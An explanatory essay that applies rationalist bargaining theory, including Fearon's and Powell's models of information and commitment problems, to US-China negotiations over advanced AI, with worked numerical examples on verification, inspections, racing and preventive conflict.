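# Commitment problems and information problems in bargaining over advanced AI

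## Why states that would gain from a deal can fail to reach one

Bargaining theory studies how parties with partly conflicting interests divide something between them, and why they sometimes fail to. Political scientists apply it to war, which they treat as a very damaging breakdown in negotiation. Their formal work on rational states centres on two obstacles. An information problem arises when each side knows things about itself that the other does not, and has a reason to mislead. A commitment problem arises when one side would later gain by breaking the deal and nothing can make it comply.

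Both obstacles bear on advanced AI, on which the United States and China opened a new round of talks in September 2026. The distinction matters in practice because many ideas for an AI agreement rely on verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping the agreement. Verification gives states information, which helps a good deal when they cannot see what their rivals have, but less when one state expects to grow much stronger and everybody can already see what it would then be free to do.

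### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon took as his central puzzle why wars recur even though they destroy lives and wealth. Whatever settlement a war ends in, the two sides could have signed it beforehand and avoided those losses, so an explanation of war has to show what stopped them. Fearon found that several familiar explanations don't show this. The lack of a world government leaves states free to fight, but it doesn't explain why they would choose to. Nor is it enough that each side expects to gain more than it loses by fighting, since a negotiated split could give both sides more than that expected gain.

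Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 100, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A should take any deal that gives it more than 50, and B should take any deal that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than they would by fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

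Suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides cA and cB. Both sides then prefer any deal that gives A between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This range is as wide as the two costs combined, and it moves up as A's chance of winning rises. If each side's cost is 0.1, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 moves the range from 0.5–0.7 to 0.7–0.9. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value each side puts on the prize, so a state that cares intensely about the outcome has a low cost even if it expects to lose many soldiers. Such a state has high resolve, meaning that it will bear a lot of cost and risk to get its way.

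This result rests on fairly weak assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to getting half for certain. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had this preference (Hitler is his possible exception), and ordinary caution widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. The prize must also be divisible, or side payments must make it so. Finally, the model treats each state as a single rational actor. It therefore leaves out leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while their soldiers and citizens bear the costs, though Fearon thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice.

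### Hidden facts and the reason to hide them

Disagreement about who would win can also prevent a deal. If A still puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 but B puts its own at 0.7, then after costs A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 60. These add up to 110, but the prize is worth only 100, so no split can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

Fearon argues that miscalculation alone does not explain war, because two rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one must have private information, meaning knowledge of its own capabilities or resolve that the other side lacks. Private information causes bargaining to fail only if something stops the side that has it from sharing it and being believed, since both sides lose by fighting and could otherwise avoid it by sharing what they know.

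States have reason to misrepresent their strength because it also affects the terms of a deal. In the example, if B persuades A that the two are evenly matched, the bargaining range moves from 50–70 down to 40–60, and B gains about 10 without fighting. A knows that a weak B has every reason to claim this, so it discounts whatever B says. Fearon proves, in a model of hidden strength, that if B loses nothing by making an announcement and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change. To be believed, B has to do something a weaker state would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can cause the war they were meant to avoid.

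States also hide their strength. Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known as much, they might have made the concessions over Korea and Manchuria that Japan wanted. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win.

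Fearon reports that leaders in a crisis very often revise their view of how much the other side cares, but he knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness led them to conclude that their own army was weaker than they had thought. He therefore suspects that many disagreements about relative strength arise because the question is difficult and analysts read the same facts differently. This would matter for AI, since people who have tried the same models can disagree widely about what the next ones will do, and disclosure would narrow such disagreements without ending them.

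### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal can fail even when every side knows the others' capabilities, costs and aims, a condition theorists call complete information. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather that both lived in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to stop them, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not help either, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

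States face the same temptation when striking first gives an advantage. In the earlier example, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if A strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A now expects 65 from striking first and will not keep the peace for less. B expects 0.55 × 100 − 10 = 45 from striking first, so it will not keep the peace if A holds more than 55. Both know that a peaceful division could leave them better off than a war, but under any division at least one of them would expect to gain by striking first. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused wars by itself. He does not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they believed strongly in the offensive. He thinks first-strike advantages more often do harm by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

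The version of the commitment problem most relevant to AI arises when the balance of power changes over time. Suppose A and B agree today that A gets 60, and both know that A's chance of winning a fight will rise from 0.6 to 0.8 next year. Fighting will then be worth 70 to A, so A will want at least that much whatever it signed. Such a change in what each side could win by fighting or coercion is called a power shift, with A as the rising state and B as the declining state. A may be sincere when it signs, and B may suspect no malice, but B can still foresee what A will be able to demand. B may accept this, or it may consider a preventive attack, which means using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, gives an exact condition for how large and fast the shift must be before B prefers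 to fight.

### Prizes that cannot be split

Fearon allowed that rational states might also fail to reach a deal because the thing they are bargaining over cannot be divided. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and a throne cannot be split. If every possible outcome lies outside the bargaining range, there is no deal that both states would accept.

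Fearon gave little weight to the idea that states fail to reach a deal because the thing in dispute can't be divided. States can pay one another or link issues. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did when they shared out construction contracts. Two candidates could in principle have alternated as king of Spain, but nobody proposed it because it would have seemed absurd to people at home. Fearon therefore blamed domestic politics and convention more than the nature of thrones.

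Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate obstacle. Suppose A and B cannot divide the prize of 100, and agree to draw lots for it with A's chance set at 0.6. A expects 60 from the draw and B expects 40, compared with 50 and 30 from a fight, so both prefer the draw. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and it can still start a war worth 50 to it. Powell compares this with two firms in a contract dispute, which would both save money by going to arbitration, provided that the loser could not ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. States have no way to make the result of a draw binding, so an indivisible prize is a case of the commitment problem.

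This matters for AI because the largest prize looks indivisible. Two rivals cannot both hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no other state or coalition could constrain its holder. By Powell's reasoning, the rivals could still agree on how the holder should treat everyone else, and both might much prefer that agreement to war. But they would lack a way to make the winner keep it.

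### Two questions to ask of any failure

A failure to reach a deal is an information problem if it would disappear once everyone knew everything, and a commitment problem if it would disappear once some authority enforced every promise. This distinction applies to disputes over AI as well as disputes over thrones.

On Fearon's reading, Russia and Japan would probably have reached a deal in 1904 if each had known what the other knew. An enforcer would have helped little, since they had not yet found terms to enforce. The gunslingers already know everything relevant, but they need a sheriff to enforce a deal. A draw for an indivisible prize also needs an enforcer, because the losing side could refuse to accept the result.

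Theorists can build a model in which the actors have complete information and see whether they still fight. Powell recommends this as a way to isolate the commitment problem, while accepting that real conflicts often involve both commitment and information problems. Outside a model, no one has complete information, so whether states would still fight with it is a hypothetical question, and the evidence for an answer is indirect. Sometimes neither complete information nor binding commitments would be enough on its own to produce a deal. Both problems may be present, each sufficient to prevent agreement, or the cause may lie outside the theory, as when leaders profit from a conflict or cannot win domestic support for a compromise.

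### What states bargain over in AI

Bargaining over advanced AI concerns four kinds of promise. States can promise to limit what they develop and how they use it. They can promise to disclose what they have built and what has gone wrong with it. A state in the lead can promise to share the benefits, as money, chips or access to its models. States can also promise not to attack one another's AI projects or use an advantage in AI to coerce other states.

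The bargainers are chiefly the United States and China, and their agreements so far are modest. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. In November 2026, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both understandings limit the use of AI but not its development.

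The United States and China have so far done little more about disclosure than agree to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did so in September, when they also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to official statements reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The reason to misrepresent applies here too, since a government that reports an accident also reveals something about what its models can do and how well it controls them, and it may prefer to keep quiet.

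The US and China bargain over AI's benefits through trade. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models and American export controls on AI chips among the issues that their dialogue has to settle. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations. This setting may help, because negotiators who can bargain over tariffs and chips together have the side payments that Fearon thought could make almost any dispute divisible. But a promise to keep sharing benefits, or not to coerce, is harder to rely on when the state that makes it expects to pull ahead, because that state would have to keep the promise after it no longer needed the other side's consent.

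Companies hold much of the capability that a deal would cover. ThePrint reported that before the talks, American officials worried that a future Chinese model could match Mythos, developed by the American company Anthropic, and be used in cyberattacks. They also wanted to raise allegations that Chinese firms had copied American models through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Fearon's model treats a state as one actor that knows its own strength. A government that depends on private companies may not know its own strength very well, and it has to bind those companies to a deal's terms before it can commit to them itself.

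A failed negotiation over AI can lead to outcomes other than war. The states may race, each cutting corners on safety because the other might. One may sabotage the other's data centres or software. Or they may sign nothing and carry on as before. The same reasoning applies to these cases as long as both sides lose something by not reaching a deal, and Fearon points out that economists explain expensive lawsuits in the same way. If "fighting" in the example means racing, the 10 that each side loses stands for wasted money and a higher chance of a disaster.

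The bargaining range is therefore only as wide as the parties believe the costs of racing to be. If A and B both thought that racing cost nothing, the range would shrink to the single point of 60, and neither would gain from a deal even without commitment or information problems. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump may sincerely believe that regulation would cost more than racing, or he may be holding out for better terms. The Chinese government cannot easily tell which, and it finds it just as hard to convince others that its own fears are sincere.

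## The case that hidden information is the main obstacle

On one view, the United States and China could already agree on terms for AI that both would prefer to a race, but neither knows enough about the other to find those terms. Neither government can be sure how good the other's best models are or how much risk the other would accept. Each has to guess how much to concede, and if it concedes too little, the talks fail. People who hold this view want each side to learn more about the other through intelligence, disclosure or inspection.

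### Why a state gambles that its rival is weak

A state that doesn't know its rival's strength may get better terms by offering less, but doing so raises the risk of conflict. Bargaining theorists call this the risk-return trade-off. Suppose again that A and B want a prize worth 100 and that fighting costs each of them 10. This time A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and only A knows which. B makes a single offer, and A fights unless the offer is at least as good as fighting.

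A weak A expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a fight, and a strong A expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. B can offer 60, which A will accept whether it is weak or strong, or offer 20 and hope that A is weak. The table shows what B ends up with.

| What B does | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Offers 20 | 80 | 20, after a conflict | 50 |
| Learns A's strength, then offers 20 or 60 to match | 80 | 40 | 60 |

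When B doesn't know A's strength, it does better on average by offering 20, even though this brings a 50% chance of conflict. B knows the odds exactly, so taking the risk is not a mistake. If inspectors could verify A's strength, B would make the right offer each time and there would be no conflict. A would get the same as before, so B would collect the whole gain of 10, which is the 50% chance of conflict multiplied by the 20 that a conflict wastes.

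B would stop gambling and make the safe offer if fighting cost each side more than 20, because the safe offer would then leave B with more than the 50 it can expect from gambling. A government that thinks a failed AI negotiation would be catastrophic therefore has reason to offer generous terms even to a rival it can't assess.

B would also stop gambling if it thought A was more than two-thirds likely to be strong. A weak A therefore has reason to pretend to be strong, because it gets 60 instead of 20 if it can push B's estimate past that point. For the reason Fearon gave, B will then discount even a true claim of strength. A weak A that B already overrates will also want to keep inspectors out, because it would lose 40 if they revealed its weakness.

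In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) says the Soviet leadership hoped that the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete and give way on foreign policy. American officials did believe they were behind, but they responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total was over 1,000. In the example, B can only make an offer and see whether A fights, but a real state that thinks its rival is strong can also try to catch up.

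### The uncertain years before AGI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps applies this kind of reasoning to AI in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. By AGI she means a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many domains. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments cannot tell how close a rival is to AGI, what it intends or what would provoke it. They may assume the worst, and a state that fears facing a stronger rival later may strike sooner. Kreps compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

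She expects AI to be harder to assess than nuclear weapons, because progress depends on data, code and private computing clusters, which can't be counted the way missiles can. Companies also do much of the leading work, on timelines that may not match their governments' plans, so a company could set off a crisis that no government intended.

Kreps concludes that moving faster could be safer, provided that rivals can follow one another's progress, because a quick transition would shorten the period of guesswork. Under the moderate transparency she has in mind, governments and competing companies would see test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs of capability, while developers would keep their model designs and training data private. States could show what they were doing without intrusive inspections by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use.

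She also thinks that AGI itself could reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to simulate crises, for example to estimate how sanctions would affect an economy or how likely a conflict was to escalate through proxies. If rivals ran their own systems on shared protocols, their forecasts might converge even if their aims differed. This part of her case is more speculative. The forecasts would depend on accurate information, and states would still have reason to lie about the most important facts, such as their own resolve.

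Kreps accepts that opening up may disadvantage a state whose rival stays closed, and that China might see secrecy as a way to gain an early lead. She hopes states will open up in small steps, since all of them want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation. She also acknowledges that leaders could trust an AGI's forecasts too much and escalate because of an error.

In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry skimp on safety. He writes that around 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, while by 2025 they typically described external tests lasting a few days or weeks. He thinks better procedures explain part of the change, and competition explains some of the rest.

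Kreps's argument requires both speed and transparency, but competition may reduce transparency, since a state that is racing has more to hide. A shorter period of uncertainty also helps little if governments understand less of what happens during it. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short anyway and hurrying would gain little, though her argument for transparency would still hold.

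### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Transparency is most useful where governments cannot find things out for themselves, and they can already learn a good deal about computing power. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and their chips come from a few firms. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from an independent research group, includes estimates of where the world's AI chips are, based on customs and production records. In November 2026 the group estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

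Estimates like this can be useful even when some inputs are doubtful. Smuggling is hard to measure, for instance, but analysts can estimate how much it could matter. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (which AI chips need) in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Outsiders can learn more about American companies, which disclose or leak a lot of information. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how the group converts OpenAI's yearly power figures into chip counts. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power, and Epoch AI presumes that the capacity OpenAI adds each year mirrors Nvidia's chip sales for that year. To estimate future growth, Epoch AI used an internal OpenAI forecast that capacity would rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. It also used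 testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

Computing power is only a rough guide to capability, however. The same data centre could be training a new model or serving customers, and a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips. Satellite images cannot show which algorithms a company uses, and outsiders cannot test a model it has not released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Companies can also choose how much to reveal. In December 2026, the two announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the methods.

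A government can therefore estimate a rival's AI capability within rough limits and still be unsure of the part that might decide a crisis. It is in much the same position as B, which knows that A's chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.7 but not which. Resolve is even harder to observe, because counting a government's chips doesn't reveal how much it would sacrifice to keep its lead or to catch up.

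### Why states keep inspectors out

An agreement could supply some of the missing facts by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states seldom agree to this. They start from a puzzle much like Fearon's, but about arms races instead of wars. A state could dispel the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation, by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the site or how weak the state's other forces are.

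In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough that a state tempted to cheat would expect to be caught, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by breaking the deal and attacking, or by building up its own arms. Suppose inspectors have to visit ten sites to deter cheating, but would learn enough from six visits to make an attack worthwhile. Then no number of visits meets both conditions, so the two states cannot make a deal.

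Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the rival would see the arming begin and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This result covers power that a state gains by breaking the deal. If a state grows stronger through AI work that the deal permits, inspectors will have no violation to report.

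In this model, hidden arming therefore prevents a deal only because there is also a commitment problem, since the monitoring state cannot promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn. This counts against the view that hidden information is the main obstacle. States do lack information about one another's arms, but partly because they cannot trust one another with it.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly this can go wrong. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the security office that guarded him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how Saddam was protected. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction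 as evidence that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence cannot establish this, since Saddam also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, but records of his meetings show that he worried about what inspectors would learn.

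Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept the same terms at home. Later in the decade it proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant, using a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it. These changes made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles.

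States can also avoid the trade-off by limiting only what they can watch from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which other states could track through spies and newspapers. They did not agree to limit air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production. Verifying such a limit would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because they might reveal how low its stocks of war material were. In an AI agreement, states could likewise watch large data centres from outside, but they would need inspections to verify the work going on inside. To confirm that a data centre was not training a banned model, inspectors might need to see code, training data and records of what its users were running. They could then learn how the armed forces used AI, or how to steal the best models.

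### The dead zone and the AI cartel

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, argues that two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to inspect. One is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspecting something that a state uses everywhere also reveals many other things. The paper assesses 24 weapons technologies on both properties.

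Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since a civilian programme can provide cover for a weapons programme. But the technology has few uses, and a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Ships have many uses, but outsiders can usually tell a warship from a merchant vessel without going aboard. Prospects are worst for technologies that have many uses and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as a "dead zone" for arms control. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems fall into this category, and states have failed to agree limits on almost any of them.

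In a chapter of the volume Kreps contributed to, the same two researchers place AI in the dead zone too. They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because checking a general-purpose model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it.

They propose instead an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. Weapons systems could carry technical watermarks, or run on separate hardware and isolated networks that outsiders could recognise. Companies might join to earn more from government customers, keep access to valuable markets or get help with compliance costs. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved their missiles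 to remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept launching from above ground, so each side could tell the two apart.

A cartel like this could make some military systems easier to identify, but it would do less to reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps. A state could hide a weapon by leaving off the watermark, so other members would need to check systems that their owners described as civilian. A watermark would also reveal little about how capable the underlying model was. Vaynman and Volpe assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible to rivals because companies have commercial reasons to publicise them. The Axios report weakens this assumption, since companies can now hold back their strongest models for long periods.

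### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

Even if monitoring could reveal everything, it might make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing to build a powerful new technology. Each starts with some level of capability and decides how much to invest in safety, which slows its progress. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states equally.

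In the model, how much risk the states take depends partly on their enmity, which is how much a state loses if its rival wins the race safely. At maximum enmity, a state considers its rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Risk also depends on decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If k1 and k2 are the two states' capabilities minus their investments in safety, and m is decisiveness, the first state wins with probability e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)). With a lead of 0.1, its chance of winning is about 55% when m is 2 and about 88% when m is 20.

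Learning about each other's capabilities can make the states either more or less careful. If they find a large gap, the one behind has little to gain from cutting corners, and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing. If they find a small gap, both cut corners. The effect is easiest to calculate when m is so high that the better performer always wins. The chance of avoiding disaster is then the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the race safe, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

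Whether openness makes the race safer on average depends on decisiveness (m), or how strongly performance determines who wins. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, when m was below 6, the race was safer if each state knew the other's capability. When m was above 6, it was safer if each knew only its own. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found openness more dangerous between bitter rivals, but it assumed that the better performer always won. In the newer model, states often took fewer risks, and never more, when they did not know even their own capability, because they could not tell whether cutting corners would be worthwhile.

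Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race after Khrushchev's boast as an example of the harm secrecy can do when the real gap is large. Their example of the opposite danger is the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after that launch, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. These cases show how the model might work but do not test it, since nobody measured decisiveness in either race.

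Applying the model to AI means estimating decisiveness and the gap between the rivals. Its designers expect decisiveness to be high when developers can predict progress confidently and low when a field is new. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Developers have since become much more confident that more computing power will produce more capable models, so decisiveness has probably risen. The size of the gap is less clear. The Horinger estimate suggests that China is far behind in computing power, but Vaynman and Volpe expected the two countries' technology to reach rough parity. If the gap is large, openness could calm the race. If it is small and both governments find this out, each may decide that it can win by spending less on safety.

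The model leaves out agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could be more useful where states can make agreements, because each state could then make its own restraint depend on the other's. Their warning therefore applies most directly to the kind of openness Kreps proposes, in which rivals follow each other's progress without agreeing to limit the race.

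## The case that a future stronger state cannot bind itself

Some researchers think the United States and China would struggle to reach an agreement if both expected one of them to pull far ahead in AI, because nothing could force the future leader to keep its promises. They think this problem would remain even if inspectors could settle every factual question about the two countries' AI programmes.

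### What a rising state can credibly offer

Powell states this worry as an exact condition by comparing what the declining state can secure by fighting now with the most the rising state can credibly promise it in return for peace.

Suppose a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, are bargaining over a yearly income of 1. Both value income a year away at 0.9 of income today, so the whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. War permanently destroys a fifth of it, and the winner takes the remaining 8. B would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to B.

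If B does not fight, its chance of winning falls to 0.1 next year and stays there. A could then get 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 by going to war, so it will not settle for less, whatever it has promised. That 7.2 is a year away, so it is worth 6.48 today. Since the whole stream is worth 10, B can get at most 3.52 without fighting, even if A hands over all of this year's income and promises as much of the future as it would ever be willing to give up. B can get 4.8 by fighting now, so it fights.

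A smaller fall in B's chances leaves room for a deal:

| B's chance of winning next year | What A could secure next year | Its value today | Most that A can credibly leave B | Result, if fighting now is worth 4.8 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.60 | 6.40 | A deal is possible |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 5.04 | 4.96 | A deal is possible |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 5.76 | 4.24 | B fights |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 6.48 | 3.52 | B fights |

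A can offer B enough to keep the peace if B expects its chance of winning to stay above about 0.28, but not if B expects it to fall lower.

In general terms, let V be the value of the whole stream and δ the discount factor (0.9 in the example). Let W stand for what a state can secure by fighting. The most that A can credibly offer is this year's income plus the part of the future that A could not take by force, or 1 + δ[V − W_A(next year)]. B fights if W_B(now) is larger than this. Powell rearranges the condition as follows:

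δW_A(next year) − W_A(now) > V − [W_A(now) + W_B(now)]

The left side measures how much stronger A becomes in one year. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what the two states have to share minus what they could secure by fighting. In the example, fighting now is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to A, so the left side is 6.48 − 3.2 = 3.28. This exceeds the surplus of 2, so bargaining fails.

### Why more information leaves the result unchanged

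Both states know every number in this example, so inspectors could tell B nothing new. At most, they might confirm that B's chance of winning is about to fall sharply.

War is still wasteful, because fighting is worth 4.8 to B and 3.2 to A, a total of 8, while peace would give them 10 to share. Both would prefer an agreement worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A. But both can foresee that even if B took all of this year's income, A's share of future income under the agreement would be worth 5 next year, when A could get 7.2 by force.

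Without a power shift, complete information would bring peace in this kind of model, because B would offer the least that A would accept. Powell points out that this holds however much A demands, and he thinks this makes the model a strange account of 1939. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain about Hitler's aims, and therefore more certain that no deal they could accept would satisfy him.

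### How size, speed and cost affect the outcome

Powell concludes that shifts in power are dangerous when they are large and rapid. When states value next year's income almost as much as this year's, his condition for B to fight simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in B's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ must be more than 0.25. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough, because even avoiding a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not outweigh the damage.

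The speed of the shift matters because A can make concessions to B in the years before A becomes strong. Powell's condition, which compares one year with the next, is sufficient for war but not necessary, and a slower shift can also make a deal impossible. Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 next year, then to 0.2, then to 0.05. No single year's fall meets the condition. Over the three years, A can give B at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. From then on A could secure 7.6 of the remaining 10, which leaves B 2.4, worth 1.75 today. B can therefore get at most 4.46 from peace, so it still prefers to fight for 4.8.

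If the same fall takes five years, in equal steps, a deal becomes possible. But if A and B are more patient, and value next year's income at 0.95 of this year's instead of 0.9, the five-year shift leads to war again, because B cares more about the long period in which it will be weak. A government that thinks in decades may therefore see danger in a shift that a less patient one would accept in exchange for payment.

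Powell describes another route to war that requires no shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the United States could deter the Soviet Union only by spending heavily without end, and wrote that this might oblige the country to consider starting a war at the best moment. Suppose A and B are equally strong and each receives half the prize, worth 5. If B has to spend 0.25 a year to deter A, that spending reduces the value of its share to 2.5. A war is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to B if winning would let it stop spending. An expensive, endless AI race could create the same temptation. The two states could save money by agreeing to spend less, but each would have to rely on the other's promise not to build up again.

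### Why A cannot simply pay B in advance

A would like to compensate B before the balance changes, because B would then not have to rely on A's promise. In the example, A is short by 4.8 − 3.52 = 1.28. It can hand over only this year's income, and it has already offered all of it. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later handbook chapter, calls this a kind of liquidity constraint. Fighting is more likely in bad years, when there is less to hand over.

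This limit could be severe in bargaining over AI, because most of the expected wealth lies in the future. Suppose the prize is worth 1 this year but 5 in every later year. B now fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.34, up from 0.28, because the stakes are higher but A cannot pay any more in advance.

A might borrow the money. If it borrowed 1.28, gave it to B and repaid the lender out of its later gains, A would keep 5.2 in today's terms, compared with the 3.2 it could expect from fighting. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang show in *War with Sovereign Debt* that access to credit makes peace more likely but does not guarantee it. Whether borrowing can prevent war depends largely on the price of the debt, which rises with interest rates and default risk. A state on its way to a decisive strategic advantage would be a risky borrower, because a lender could not force it to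 repay, just as B could not force it to keep a treaty. Payments from third parties, which Powell also mentions, would avoid this problem if an ally of A cared enough about peace to make them.

A rising state can also avoid preventive war by making war less rewarding for its rival. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) model a rising state that keeps trade barriers to reduce what an attacker could win. Suppose barriers halve this year's income, and A will remove them next year unless there is a war, in which case they become permanent. Fighting is then worth 2.4 to B, while peace can give it up to 0.5 + 2.52 = 3.02, so B accepts peace. They apply the model to trade between the United States and China. On their reading, removing barriers after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 made a preventive trade war more attractive, and the United States began one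 in 2018.

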